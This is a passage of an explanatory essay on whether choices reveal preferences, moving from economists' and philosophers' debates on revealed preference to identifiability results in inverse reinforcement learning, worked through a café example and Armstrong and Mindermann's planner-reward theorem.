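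Thoma also doubts that people have the mental states that mentalists need. For example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm, though both drinks are available on both days. A fixed preference for coffee doesn't fit the second day. Indifference doesn't fit either, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if her flatmate had misplaced it, making it slightly harder to get. A consistent ranking therefore needs more detailed options, such as "coffee with no meeting" and "tea before an important meeting". To cover other mornings, it would also have to include whether the milk is running low and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present.

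In everyday life, we would explain her breakfasts by saying she likes the taste of coffee and wanted steady nerves. The economist's model leaves out these mental states and ranks only the detailed options. Thoma sees little reason to believe people carry such a detailed ranking in their heads, so she interprets the ranking as a description of what they would choose.

But then the ranking doesn't seem to explain anything. If "Eve prefers lobster" just means that Eve picks lobster, her preference can't be the reason she picks it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that one can explain a choice without naming its cause, by showing that it belongs to a wider pattern. Thoma quotes a similar defense from 1949 by the economist Ian Little, who said that a map of England explains the terrain even though the mapmakers worked only from the terrain. This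 is a fair account of some explanations, but a map doesn't show the land beyond its edge, and a summary of Eve's past choices doesn't show what she would choose in a new situation.

Economists often want to know what causes choices, and behaviorists have more trouble explaining this. Someone who picks coffee over tea will usually also pick a coin toss that might win coffee over one that might win tea. If you jogged the person's hand so that they took the tea, you wouldn't expect them to switch to the coin toss for tea as well. But if you made them dislike coffee, you would expect both choices to change. The natural conclusion is that both choices have a common cause, which mentalists say is the preference.

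### Politeness, duty and belief

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that people often choose against what they would like. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy lets the other choose, and is upset when his friend takes the large apple. He says he would have taken the small one himself, and his friend asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he got. The boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, so that choice would have revealed nothing about his taste in apples. Sen also argued that someone may act out of duty to stop a wrong that does them no harm, even when they expect to be worse off for it.

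Sen later showed that manners can also make a sensible person look inconsistent. A polite guest takes nothing if one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. The guest has chosen nothing over an apple and an apple over nothing, which violates Samuelson's consistency condition. An economist can remove the inconsistency by treating "take the last apple" as a separate option, but has to realize that the guest cares whether the apple is the last one.

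Hausman accepts Sen's examples but draws a different conclusion from them. For him, a preference ranks options by everything the person considers relevant, including manners and duty. The polite boy therefore prefers to take the small apple, all things considered, even though it may not be better for him. On this reading, Sen has shown that preferences differ from self-interest, which is compatible with people always choosing what they prefer.

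*Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) objects to behaviorism on the grounds that choices also depend on beliefs. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (Berneman) sets out Hausman's example of an investor who buys one stock rather than another. If the investor buys stock A expecting it to return 8% and stock B to return 5%, the purchase fits a preference for larger returns. If the investor expected 5% from A and 8% from B, the same purchase would fit a preference for smaller returns, or for something else about A, such as a cleaner business. With suitable beliefs, any set of choices fits any set of preferences.

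Two investors with identical past purchases may respond differently to new information if they had different reasons for buying. Suppose both bought stock A, one for the money and the other because the company is clean. If they learn from a convincing report that A will return only 3%, the first will sell it and the second will probably keep it. An economist who relied only on their past purchases would have to make the same forecast for both.

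Berneman adds that knowing a person's beliefs may not be enough to infer their preferences from their choices. An investor who wants larger returns and correctly believes that a soybean fund will provide them might still buy a different fund by mistake or in a moment of emotion. An observer who knew the investor's beliefs would then wrongly conclude that the investor prefers smaller returns.

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses only how to vote, but the vote makes little sense unless the voter cares who wins. In game theory, economists assign each player a value for every outcome, including outcomes that only another player can bring about. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* treats this as an especially clear argument against doing without mental states. *How mindless is standard economics really?* also argues that standard economics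 has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal.

### Can behaviorists make room for beliefs?

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, holds that a preference is a pattern in a person's choices, but concedes that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, though only to describe their options. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, two people eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. One likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while the other would rather eat at Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. On Thoma's account, Vesuvio was not among the mistaken diner's options, so the choice reveals nothing about how that person ranks the two restaurants.

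To apply this, an economist must describe each option in a way that fits the person's beliefs and includes any feature the person notices that would change the choice, such as the meeting in Thoma's breakfast example.

Hausman has replied that Thoma then has to count the two diners as making different choices, even though they did exactly the same thing. Nobody can tell which choice either of them made by watching them walk into the restaurant. This is awkward for behaviorism, which was attractive because choices were supposed to be observable.

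Hausman also objects to defining preferences as hypothetical choices. Suppose someone has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Saying that they would choose the toast if they believed both were available means that they are now disposed to choose it given that belief. Hausman thinks this disposition is what mentalists call a preference.

The rule about features has a further problem. A person at breakfast may notice the color of the mug, the number of tea bags left and the time of the meeting. The economist has to include only the features that would change the choice. The obvious reason a feature would change it is that the person cares about that feature, so the economist seems to be using information about motives without calling it that. Thoma could answer that the economist needs to know only that meetings make a difference, not why. That answer is reasonable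 when the record includes mornings with and without meetings. Otherwise, the economist needs another source of information.

In *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental* (2019), Guala rejects both the behavioural and the mental view of preferences. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different things can underlie the same disposition. On this account, a committee or a robot could have preferences without anything like a human mind. Hausman accepts this and now presents mentalism as an account of human preferences only.

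### Preferences as unobservable causes

Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which physicists can't directly observe either. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans to find out how people lived, and biologists study fossils to learn how life evolved. In the same way, economists could observe only choices and still have theories about what causes them. Dietrich and List also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices, because sciences often acquire new kinds of evidence, as biology did with better microscopes.

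They also point to the history of psychology and linguistics, where behaviorism lost influence after Noam Chomsky criticized it in 1959. Children learning to talk make some kinds of grammatical mistakes and almost never make others, which is hard to explain if they learn only by trial and error from what they hear. To explain this pattern, researchers had to ask what was happening in children's minds.

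This comparison shows that preferences could be real even though nobody can see them, but not that they are. Physicists once believed in the ether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light, and later gave it up. They still believe in electrons because many different kinds of experiment give consistent results about them. A case for preferences would need similar consistency between methods, which is what Campbell and Fiske asked of psychological tests.

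Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that reducing decision theory to neuroscience would be a mistake. For Dietrich and List, something counts as a preference because it combines with beliefs to produce choices, whatever it is made of. Like behaviorists, they therefore don't need to explain how the brain works, which removes much of the advantage that Thoma claims for behaviorism.

The remaining dispute is over how much someone commits to by ascribing a preference. Suppose an economist has watched Thoma's breakfasts only on days without meetings and concludes that she prefers coffee. This is correct as a summary of those breakfasts but false as a claim about what produces her choices, because the same process would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. Mentalists, who make the second kind of claim, run a greater risk of being wrong, but their claims also cover mornings that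 nobody has observed.

### The best interpretation of a person

The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett took a position between these two, known as interpretivism. They held that we are right to ascribe a preference to someone if it belongs to the interpretation that makes the most sense of their choices, words and beliefs together. On this view, no single choice reveals a preference, but a preference need not correspond to a separate object in the head either.

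Davidson argued that an interpreter has to begin with charity, assuming that the other person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. Otherwise the interpreter could explain any action with a strange enough combination of desires and beliefs. Davidson also thought that reasons have to cause the action they explain. Berneman quotes Davidson's example of Oedipus, who killed his father and could have had good reasons to do so without killing him for those reasons.

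Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Decision theory would help, since Lewis regarded it as a tidied-up version of what everyone already knows about how people act. Lewis said that if two equally perfect interpretations of Karl remained, this would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the rules for interpreting people.

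Dennett was more willing to accept a tie. But he insisted that preferences are real patterns, and imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords, including the exact sounds the broker makes when ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians would still miss something if they didn't realize that the broker could have placed the same order by letter, or in different words, and moved the market in the same way.

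An interpretivist has a good answer to Hausman's investor example. A desire for smaller returns fits the purchase, but if the investor also complained about high fees or worried about paying for retirement, a charitable interpretation would support the ordinary explanation. However, charity is an assumption that interpreters bring to the evidence, and it can mislead them about people who really are confused or who want unusual things.

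### What the four uses require

Behaviorism is adequate for summarizing past choices. If a commuter's bus rides have already been counted, a mentalist who adds a theory of the commuter's mind doesn't improve the summary and adds a claim that could be false.

Treating a preference as a pattern in a person's choices is nearly adequate for predicting choices in the same setting, but "the same setting" has to include what the person believes. If a bus commuter hears a false rumor of a strike, the commuter drives, even though the fare and timetable haven't changed. Forecasters can usually ignore this because most people's beliefs about their bus service don't change much from week to week.

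Predicting what people would do in different circumstances takes more than a record of their past choices. In another of Guala's examples, two neighbors refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. One would like the fair to go ahead but expects nobody else to contribute. The other hates Christmas fairs. Their past choices are the same, but if the rest of the street started giving, the first neighbor would probably join in and the second would not. The first neighbor also feels regret when the fair doesn't take place. A mentalist can explain why this regret is useful evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer's rule would exclude it, while Clarke could use it as evidence about what the neighbor would do.

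Even Clarke needs an assumption about which hypothetical choices count. Eve might order salad in a world where lobster had once made her very ill, but this hardly shows that she prefers salad now. Clarke therefore excludes circumstances so far-fetched that Eve's ordinary preferences would differ, and admits that this keeps the definition from fully replacing ordinary preferences. The Danish car-tax simulation also depends on preferences staying the same. Mentalists have to assume this too, but they can at least look for evidence in what drivers say about why they buy cars.

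Someone acting on another person's behalf needs to know what that person was trying to get. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* gives an example in which a person bets on a coin, with blueberries and huckleberries as the prizes. After six heads in a row, the person asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, they ask for the reverse. If the coin is fair, both bets give a 50% chance of blueberries. But suppose the person thinks a run has a 60% chance of ending on the next toss. Each bet then looks to them like the better way to get blueberries, so a friend could safely buy them some. If they just enjoy betting on a change, the same bets don't show which berry they like. The friend has to decide whether the person is making a mistake, and can't tell from the bets alone.

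Mentalists face a similar problem. Hausman notes that someone can prefer one party to win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect their own interests. So even a perfectly measured preference may be a poor guide to what would benefit the person, and a helper has to decide whether to serve the person's preferences or their welfare.

A smoker may say they want to quit and still buy cigarettes. An interpretivist would consider both the statement and the purchase, but the principle of charity, which is to interpret people as largely rational, doesn't determine which to believe. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this choice because they are skeptical of any welfare economics that does more than ask whether an outcome is efficient given people's revealed preferences. By that standard, the smoker is better off with the cigarettes they buy.

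## Can different preferences produce exactly the same behavior?

Two investors can buy the same stock for different reasons, and an observer who doesn't know what they believe can't tell those reasons apart. But different preferences can produce exactly the same behavior even when a person knows where every action leads and chooses sensibly, and a researcher who knows this can watch indefinitely. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which preferences do so. The difference is often harmless. It causes trouble mainly when somebody changes the person's surroundings, and predicting behavior after such a change is a common reason for inferring preferences.

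### What a shopping record leaves open

One-off purchases are the simplest case. Suppose the earlier shopper, with $7 a week for apples and bread, instead buys more of whichever is cheaper. When an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, they buy five apples and one loaf, and when the prices swap, they buy one apple and five loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost $11, so their choices pass the consistency test.

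Afriat's theorem shows how little this pins down. Its inequalities, with U for utility and λ for the value of an extra dollar, become

U(bread-heavy) − U(apple-heavy) ≤ 4λ(first week)

U(apple-heavy) − U(bread-heavy) ≤ 4λ(second week).

If both λs are 1, the bread-heavy basket can be anything from 4 units better than the apple-heavy one to 4 units worse. Preferences at the two ends of this range predict opposite choices if the shopper could take either basket for free. We can settle some other comparisons from the record. In the first week, three apples and two loaves would also have cost $7, so that basket can't be better than the one the shopper bought.

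Even a complete ranking fits many utility functions. Cubing every utility changes the numbers but not their order, so the shopper would buy the same things. An economist therefore can't say that the shopper likes one basket twice as much as another.

A shopper can also pass the consistency test without having a ranking. Suppose the shopper picks at random each week from all the mixes that cost exactly $7, including fractions of an apple or loaf. To violate the axiom, the shopper has to buy fewer than 2⅓ apples in the first week and fewer than 2⅓ loaves in the second. Each happens a third of the time, so both happen a ninth of the time, and the shopper passes in eight cases out of nine. If prices stay the same and the shopper gets a raise, even a random shopper always passes, because anything that uses up the new budget was too expensive under the old one. Passing the test is good evidence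 of a stable ranking only if a random shopper would probably have failed it.

Choice frequencies contain more information than single purchases, but they still don't determine the zero point. The tea drinker's values for tea and coffee could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, works out which conclusions depend on the zero point. Predicted choice shares don't, but percentage changes in welfare usually do. If the value of tea rises by 1, the average value of being able to choose rises by 0.81 in either case. That is a 62% improvement if coffee's value is 0, but only 0.8% if it is 100. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in Kelvin. In the standard model, an economist can avoid the problem by reporting the change in dollars, since subtraction removes the zero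 point and dividing by the value of a dollar removes the scale.

### A home, a café and two rewards

When choices come in sequences, an action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

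The general recipe for building rival explanations is called reward shaping. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, β is the discount factor and E is the average over the states that might come next. The added terms work like a loan. On the way into a state, the person receives an advance of β times h. One step later they repay h, which was worth exactly the advance when they took it. Whatever route they follow, the advances and repayments cancel, except for the h of the state where they started, which they can no longer change.

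Suppose there are two places, home and a café, and β is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for staying at the café and 0 for everything else. Let h be 0 at home and 10 at the café. Walking to the café then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, staying there earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving earns 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. In the table, an action's long-run value is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the highest long-run value available at the next step.

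| Action | True reward | Long-run value | Rival reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, walk to the café | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| At home, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| At the café, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At the café, leave | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

The true reward describes someone who likes sitting in the café. The rival reward describes someone who loves the walk there, gets nothing from the café itself, and hates leaving. Under both, walking beats staying home by 0.9, and staying at the café beats leaving by 1.9, so a perfect maximizer would go to the café and stay there.

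Someone who follows the softmax rule would also behave identically under the two rewards. They would walk 67% of the time when at home, and stay 84% of the time when at the café. (The gaps in value are then 0.69 and 1.69, because the person's future includes some less rewarding choices too.)

Suppose a diversion sends everyone who leaves home back to their own front door. Under the true reward, walking and staying home are both worth nothing, so the person is indifferent and softmax predicts an even split. Under the rival reward, each lap earns 9 and an endless series of laps is worth 90, so a perfect maximizer would walk forever and a softmax chooser would walk 99.99% of the time. The rival's prediction is absurd, even though both rewards fitted the old behavior equally well.

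The absurd prediction comes from attaching the 9 to the act of walking. Andrew Ng and colleagues, who introduced reward shaping in 1999, attached the extra terms to the place where the agent arrives. The 9 would then be a bonus for reaching the café and would disappear if the walk led home. But every walk in the record ended at the café, so we can't tell from the record whether the 9 was for walking or for arriving. Skalse and Abate find that letting rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action reveals more ambiguity of this kind. For example, in a game with even odds, one gambler might value winning at 2 and losing at 0, while another values both at 1 because the fun is in playing. The average is 1 for both gamblers, so they would play equally often until someone changed the odds.

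### How much the policy determines

As with tea and coffee, a softmax policy reveals only the differences in value between the actions in each state. Here these are differences in long-run value, and the policy doesn't show how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from future rewards.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the café example, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, and the undetermined numbers are h(home) and h(café).

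Rust showed in 1994 that choices over time don't determine the reward without further assumptions. In 2002 the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that, in dynamic discrete choice models with a known discount factor and known transitions, reward shaping accounts for essentially all of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for inverse reinforcement learning. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both. Infinitely many reward functions therefore fit the same policy, and we can know exactly which ones they are.

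People who always choose an option with the highest reward reveal even less about their preferences. If someone always walks to the café, walking must be at least as good for them as staying home, but the advantage could be 0.9 or 900. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward would also fit this behavior, because all actions would then be equally good. If the person walks only 67% of the time, a researcher who knows how much randomness to expect can infer how large the advantage is.

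### A reward that fits any behavior

The simplest reward that fits a softmax policy is the logarithm of the policy itself:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. For the café visitor this gives −0.41 for walking, −1.09 for staying home, −0.17 for staying at the café and −1.86 for leaving. Softmax turns logarithms back into the original probabilities. The long-run value of each place is the logarithm of the sum of its probabilities, which is log 1, or 0. Since both places are worth 0, the future doesn't affect the choice, and the fit is perfect.

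This reward is useless for predicting what the person would do if actions led somewhere new, because it only restates the policy. If the walk led home, both places would still be worth 0, so the reward predicts that the person would still walk 67% of the time. It predicts the same behavior no matter where actions lead.

The café visitor's choices also fit any discount factor equally well. The visitor could plan carefully for the future or never think about it. This is a simple case of another result by Magnac and Thesmar. As *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes, choice probabilities can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs without restrictions on preferences.

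Some researchers inadvertently treat something similar to log π as a preference. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator cares only about the present. Testing such a method on more choices from the same setting would not reveal the mistake.

### Assuming that one action's reward is known

Econometricians usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Kang gives the example of Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, which fixes the reward of replacing an engine by taking the replacement cost as given.

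To see how this works, suppose we know that moving between home and the café is worth 0 in both directions. The long-run value of a place then equals 0.9 times the value of the other place, minus the logarithm of the probability of moving there:

V(home) = 0.9 V(café) + 0.408

V(café) = 0.9 V(home) + 1.856.

The solution is V ≈ 10.9 for home and V ≈ 11.7 for the café. Any other reward follows from r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − 0.9 V(s′), which correctly gives 1 for staying at the café and 0 for staying home.

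But someone else might think it more natural to assume that staying put is worth 0 in both places, since a person who stays put does nothing. The same calculation then gives 9 for walking to the café and −10 for leaving it, which is exactly the rival reward, that of the person who walks in circles. Both assumptions sound plausible and lead to rewards that fit the record perfectly, but only the first recovers the true reward.

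Kang calls the assumption a normalization because it doesn't restrict which behavior the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value gives the wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions. Both are right, and Kang's point makes Rawat and Rust's more worrying. Whatever the person does, some reward satisfies the assumption, so no behavior in the original setting can show that the assumption is false.

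The value therefore has to come from another source, which can sometimes be a price or a second set of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that it is enough to know the average reward over several actions in each state. In medicine, a researcher might get this average from records of how patients fared under standard care. Using these records seems safer than assuming that doing nothing has a value of zero, at least if the recorded outcomes are what the doctors cared about.

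In other cases researchers rely on an option to quit. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialized fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. In the model, quitting always has a value of zero, and readers who quit never come back. Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to predict that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. Giving quitting the same value throughout is reasonable if readers always have equally good things to do instead, but less so if many of them start a series on vacation and quit when they go back to work.

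### Assuming that only the state matters

Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. This assumption rules out the rival reward, which gives 9 for walking from home and 0 for staying there, but it also rules out the true reward, which gives 1 for staying at the café and 0 for leaving.

A researcher with enough data would notice this mistake. If only the place mattered, the person would be equally likely to choose the café as their next stop from home or from the café, since the same future would follow. But they choose it 67% of the time from home and 84% of the time from the café, which no state-only reward fits. With a short record, the researcher might attribute the difference to chance.

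Methods that rely on this assumption can work well where it is true. Fu and colleagues used it in adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behavior from a program's and builds a reward from the classifier's scores. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with an older imitation method failed completely, while one trained with the new method's reward learned to crawl.

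According to Kang, the guarantee behind this method requires, besides a state-only reward, that the outcome of every action be certain, that the available moves connect the states in a suitable way, and that training reach an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Economists have particular trouble with the state-only condition because buying something usually means paying for it, and paying is part of the action.

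Behavior may not reveal even a true state-only reward if people have no control over the relevant states. Suppose a worker alternates between day weeks and night weeks whatever they do. With β at 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward of every day week and subtract 10 from every night week without changing any of the worker's decisions. The worker may hate nights, but their choices at work won't show it because they can't avoid working nights.

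Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward more directly, for example by assuming that it is a weighted sum of a few features, such as minutes and tolls. Few of the alternative rewards produced by reward shaping would have that form. Shehab and colleagues study people or machines whose rewards change over time, and look for the explanation with the fewest changes or the fewest features. It is sensible to favor simple explanations, but a person's actual reward may be more complicated than the simplest one that fits.

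### Watching the same person in two environments

Researchers can get the missing information by observing behavior in a second environment, without guessing a reward. For example, they could watch the café visitor both before and during the diversion.

During the diversion, the person sets out half the time. Both actions lead home, so the even split shows that walking is worth as much as staying. Walking's advantage of 0.69 before the diversion must therefore have come entirely from being at the café next. Dividing by the discount factor shows that being at the café is worth 0.76 more than being at home. At the café, staying had an advantage of 1.69 over leaving. Being at the café next again accounts for 0.69 of this, and the remaining 1 is the reward for staying. The researcher has recovered the true reward, apart from a constant added to everything, which doesn't affect any choice.

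Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general if the two environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the person discounts the future. The reward has to be the same in both, and the person has to understand the new environment and plan accordingly. If the café visitor hadn't heard about the diversion, they would still walk 67% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that they enjoy the walk.

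Observing behavior in a second, different environment doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if one choice of h in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same rival reward. Watching the shift worker in a second factory that also alternates days and nights would therefore not reveal their dislike of nights.

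Small differences help little in practice. Suppose that, instead of meeting a diversion, the person fails to reach the café on one walk in twenty. The theorem still applies, but the researcher now has to divide a tiny change in behavior by 0.045. An error of one percentage point in the measured share of walks would then shift the estimated advantage of being at the café by about 1, which is more than the true figure of 0.76. With the diversion, the same error would shift it by about 0.05.

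Two later papers address questions other than full recovery of the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines when a reward learned from several experts will work in a new environment. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper shows that this can be guaranteed even when the reward remains partly ambiguous. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) address limited data. Their algorithm collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in those environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the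 alternatives.

These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the researcher knows how noisy the expert is. They suit a robotics lab, which can change the friction of a table between demonstrations. Economists have to wait for a road closure or a new law to change people's circumstances, and other things tend to change at the same time.

A deadline can help identify the reward, as a second environment can. Cao and colleagues show that a researcher can recover the reward if it stays the same over time, the researcher knows what the end is worth to the person, and the person's actions affect their future in enough different ways. If the café visitor leaves town tomorrow, has one choice left, and gains nothing from where they end up, they will set out from home half the time and stay at the café 73% of the time. Because the future doesn't affect this last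 choice, the choices in each place show the differences in immediate reward.

### Which predictions survive the ambiguity?

A researcher may not need to know which reward is the true one. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, set out when a counterfactual prediction is the same for every reward that fits. The café shows how much depends on the change in question. Here is how often a softmax chooser would set out from home:

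| Change | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Each stay at the café costs 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| The reward for walking halves | 67% | 42% |
| The walk leads back home | 50% | 99.99% |

A penalty of known size changes both rewards by the same amount, so they still differ only by shaping. Halving the reward for walking has no effect under the true reward, where it is 0, but lowers the rival reward by 4.5. Changing where the walk leads also breaks the equivalence, because the rival's earlier additions and later deductions no longer cancel out.

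Every reward that fits the behavior also gives the same comparisons between ways of behaving, as long as the environment stays the same. Starting from home, walking to the café and staying there is worth 9 more than never going out. The rival reward gives the same difference, and so does the logarithm of the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the logarithm of the policy matches any reward that fits in this way. An assistant could therefore recommend the café without knowing why the person goes. It couldn't safely offer to drive them there, because driving is a new action and a person with the rival reward would miss the walk.

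Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply their conditions to firms that enter and leave a market and to decisions about how to use farmland. In each case, they find that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the behavior, while others depend on the researcher's assumptions. A policy's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can predict its effects. A subsidy might be a fixed payment, like the charge at the café, or it might change what a farmer can do with the land next year, more like the diversion.

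According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), even adding a known amount to payoffs can have unpredictable effects when several players respond to each other. Suppose a government pays one of two rival shops to stay open later. The other shop may change its hours in response, which changes what the first shop can expect from each of its own actions. The payment looks like the charge at the café, but it can also change where the first shop's actions lead.

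When rewards that fit the same behavior give different predictions, a researcher can report a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the narrowest range that the data and assumptions allow. Suppose we assume only that walking is no better than staying home and at most 1 worse. Then the person would set out between 27% and 50% of the time during the diversion. This range is less satisfying than a single number, but it excludes the person who walks in circles, and a reader can see which assumption rules that person out.

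Researchers who need a single number can at least choose their assumptions with the question in mind. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) starts from the prediction a researcher wants and examines which quantities to fix in advance so that small errors in them affect that prediction least. For the café during the diversion, the quantity that matters is how walking compares with staying home. A researcher could ask the person whether they enjoy the walk.

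## Can preferences be told apart from beliefs and mistakes?

An observer can be unsure what someone likes even when that person knows what each option leads to and plans sensibly. Most people's preferences are harder to infer, because people believe false rumors, forget things and give in to temptation. The observer then has to use the same choices to work out both what a person wants and what mistakes they make.

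### A stop at the doughnut shop

In an example from Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, someone who seems to be heading for a vegetarian café stops at a doughnut shop. Perhaps they like doughnuts better than anything the café serves and were going to the doughnut shop all along. Or they may have wanted the café meal but given in when they smelled the doughnuts, or wrongly remembered that the café closes on Mondays. A friend buying them lunch should bring a doughnut in the first case and the café meal in the other two.

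Psychologists often model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + k × delay. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6, the meal is worth 10 and k is 0.1 per minute. The shop is ten minutes from home and the café is ten minutes further on. At home, the doughnut's discounted value is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the meal's is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so the person sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut's discounted value is 6 and the meal's is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so they buy the doughnut. They would never switch with the constant discount factor that most IRL methods use, because walking ten minutes closer would raise both discounted values by the same proportion.

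Further observations can separate the three explanations:

| Further observation | Taste | Temptation | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend tells them the café is open | Doughnut | Doughnut | Café |
| They order lunch at breakfast | Doughnut | Café | Doughnut |
| An equally short route avoids the shop | Walks past the shop | Avoids the shop, if they know their weakness | Walks past the shop |

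The first two rows are enough to tell the explanations apart, since no two explanations give the same pair of answers. But the second row helps only if an order placed at breakfast is better evidence of what the person wants than a purchase at the shop. Someone could argue the opposite, that people order at breakfast to seem virtuous and find out what they want when they smell it at the shop.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

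Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't show whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and forgetfulness. They assume, in the observer's favor, that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, and only has to infer the planner and the reward function from the policy.

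The smallest possible case is a single choice between the doughnut and the café, with one reward function that favors the doughnut and another that favors the café. A planner has to name a choice for each reward function, so only four planners exist. One picks whatever the reward favors, one picks the opposite, one always picks the doughnut and one always picks the café. Four planners and two rewards make eight possible people, and four of them buy the doughnut:

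- a rational person who likes doughnuts better
- a perverse person who likes the café better and always does the worse thing
- a person with a fixed doughnut habit who likes doughnuts better
- a person with the same habit who likes the café better.

Two of the four like doughnuts better and two like the café better. If the observer first thought all eight were equally likely, they learn nothing about the person's taste from the purchase.

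The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof needs only a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

An assistant that knows nothing about the planner can't act safely either. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that for anything such an assistant does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible. If a person values one lunch at 1 and the other at −1, bringing the wrong one loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever lunch the person prefers, and no other plan has a better worst case.

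### Why new surroundings don't help

Many ambiguities about rewards, such as whether someone enjoys a café or the walk there, disappear when the observer sees the person somewhere new. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that remains. A person who always takes the best action under a reward R behaves identically to one who always takes the worst action under −R, because the best action under R is the worst under −R on every street plan.

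The same argument applies to people who are only partly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner p as the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Pairing the reversed planner with the negative of the original reward produces the original behavior, because the two negations cancel. Someone who likes the café but has a weakness for doughnuts therefore behaves the same way in every situation as someone with the reversed planner who dislikes the café.

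An everyday habit is easier to rule out, because someone who buys doughnuts purely from habit would still buy them after hearing that the café was open. But the fixed habit in the theorem is the person's entire policy, including how they react to news, so it fits whatever they do.

A blog post by one of the pair, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with a joke theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but a physicist would get the same answers from either. With preferences, the choice matters because an assistant that believes a person's preferences are R and one that believes they are −R would predict the same lunch but try to bring about opposite outcomes.

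### Does simplicity favor the true explanation?

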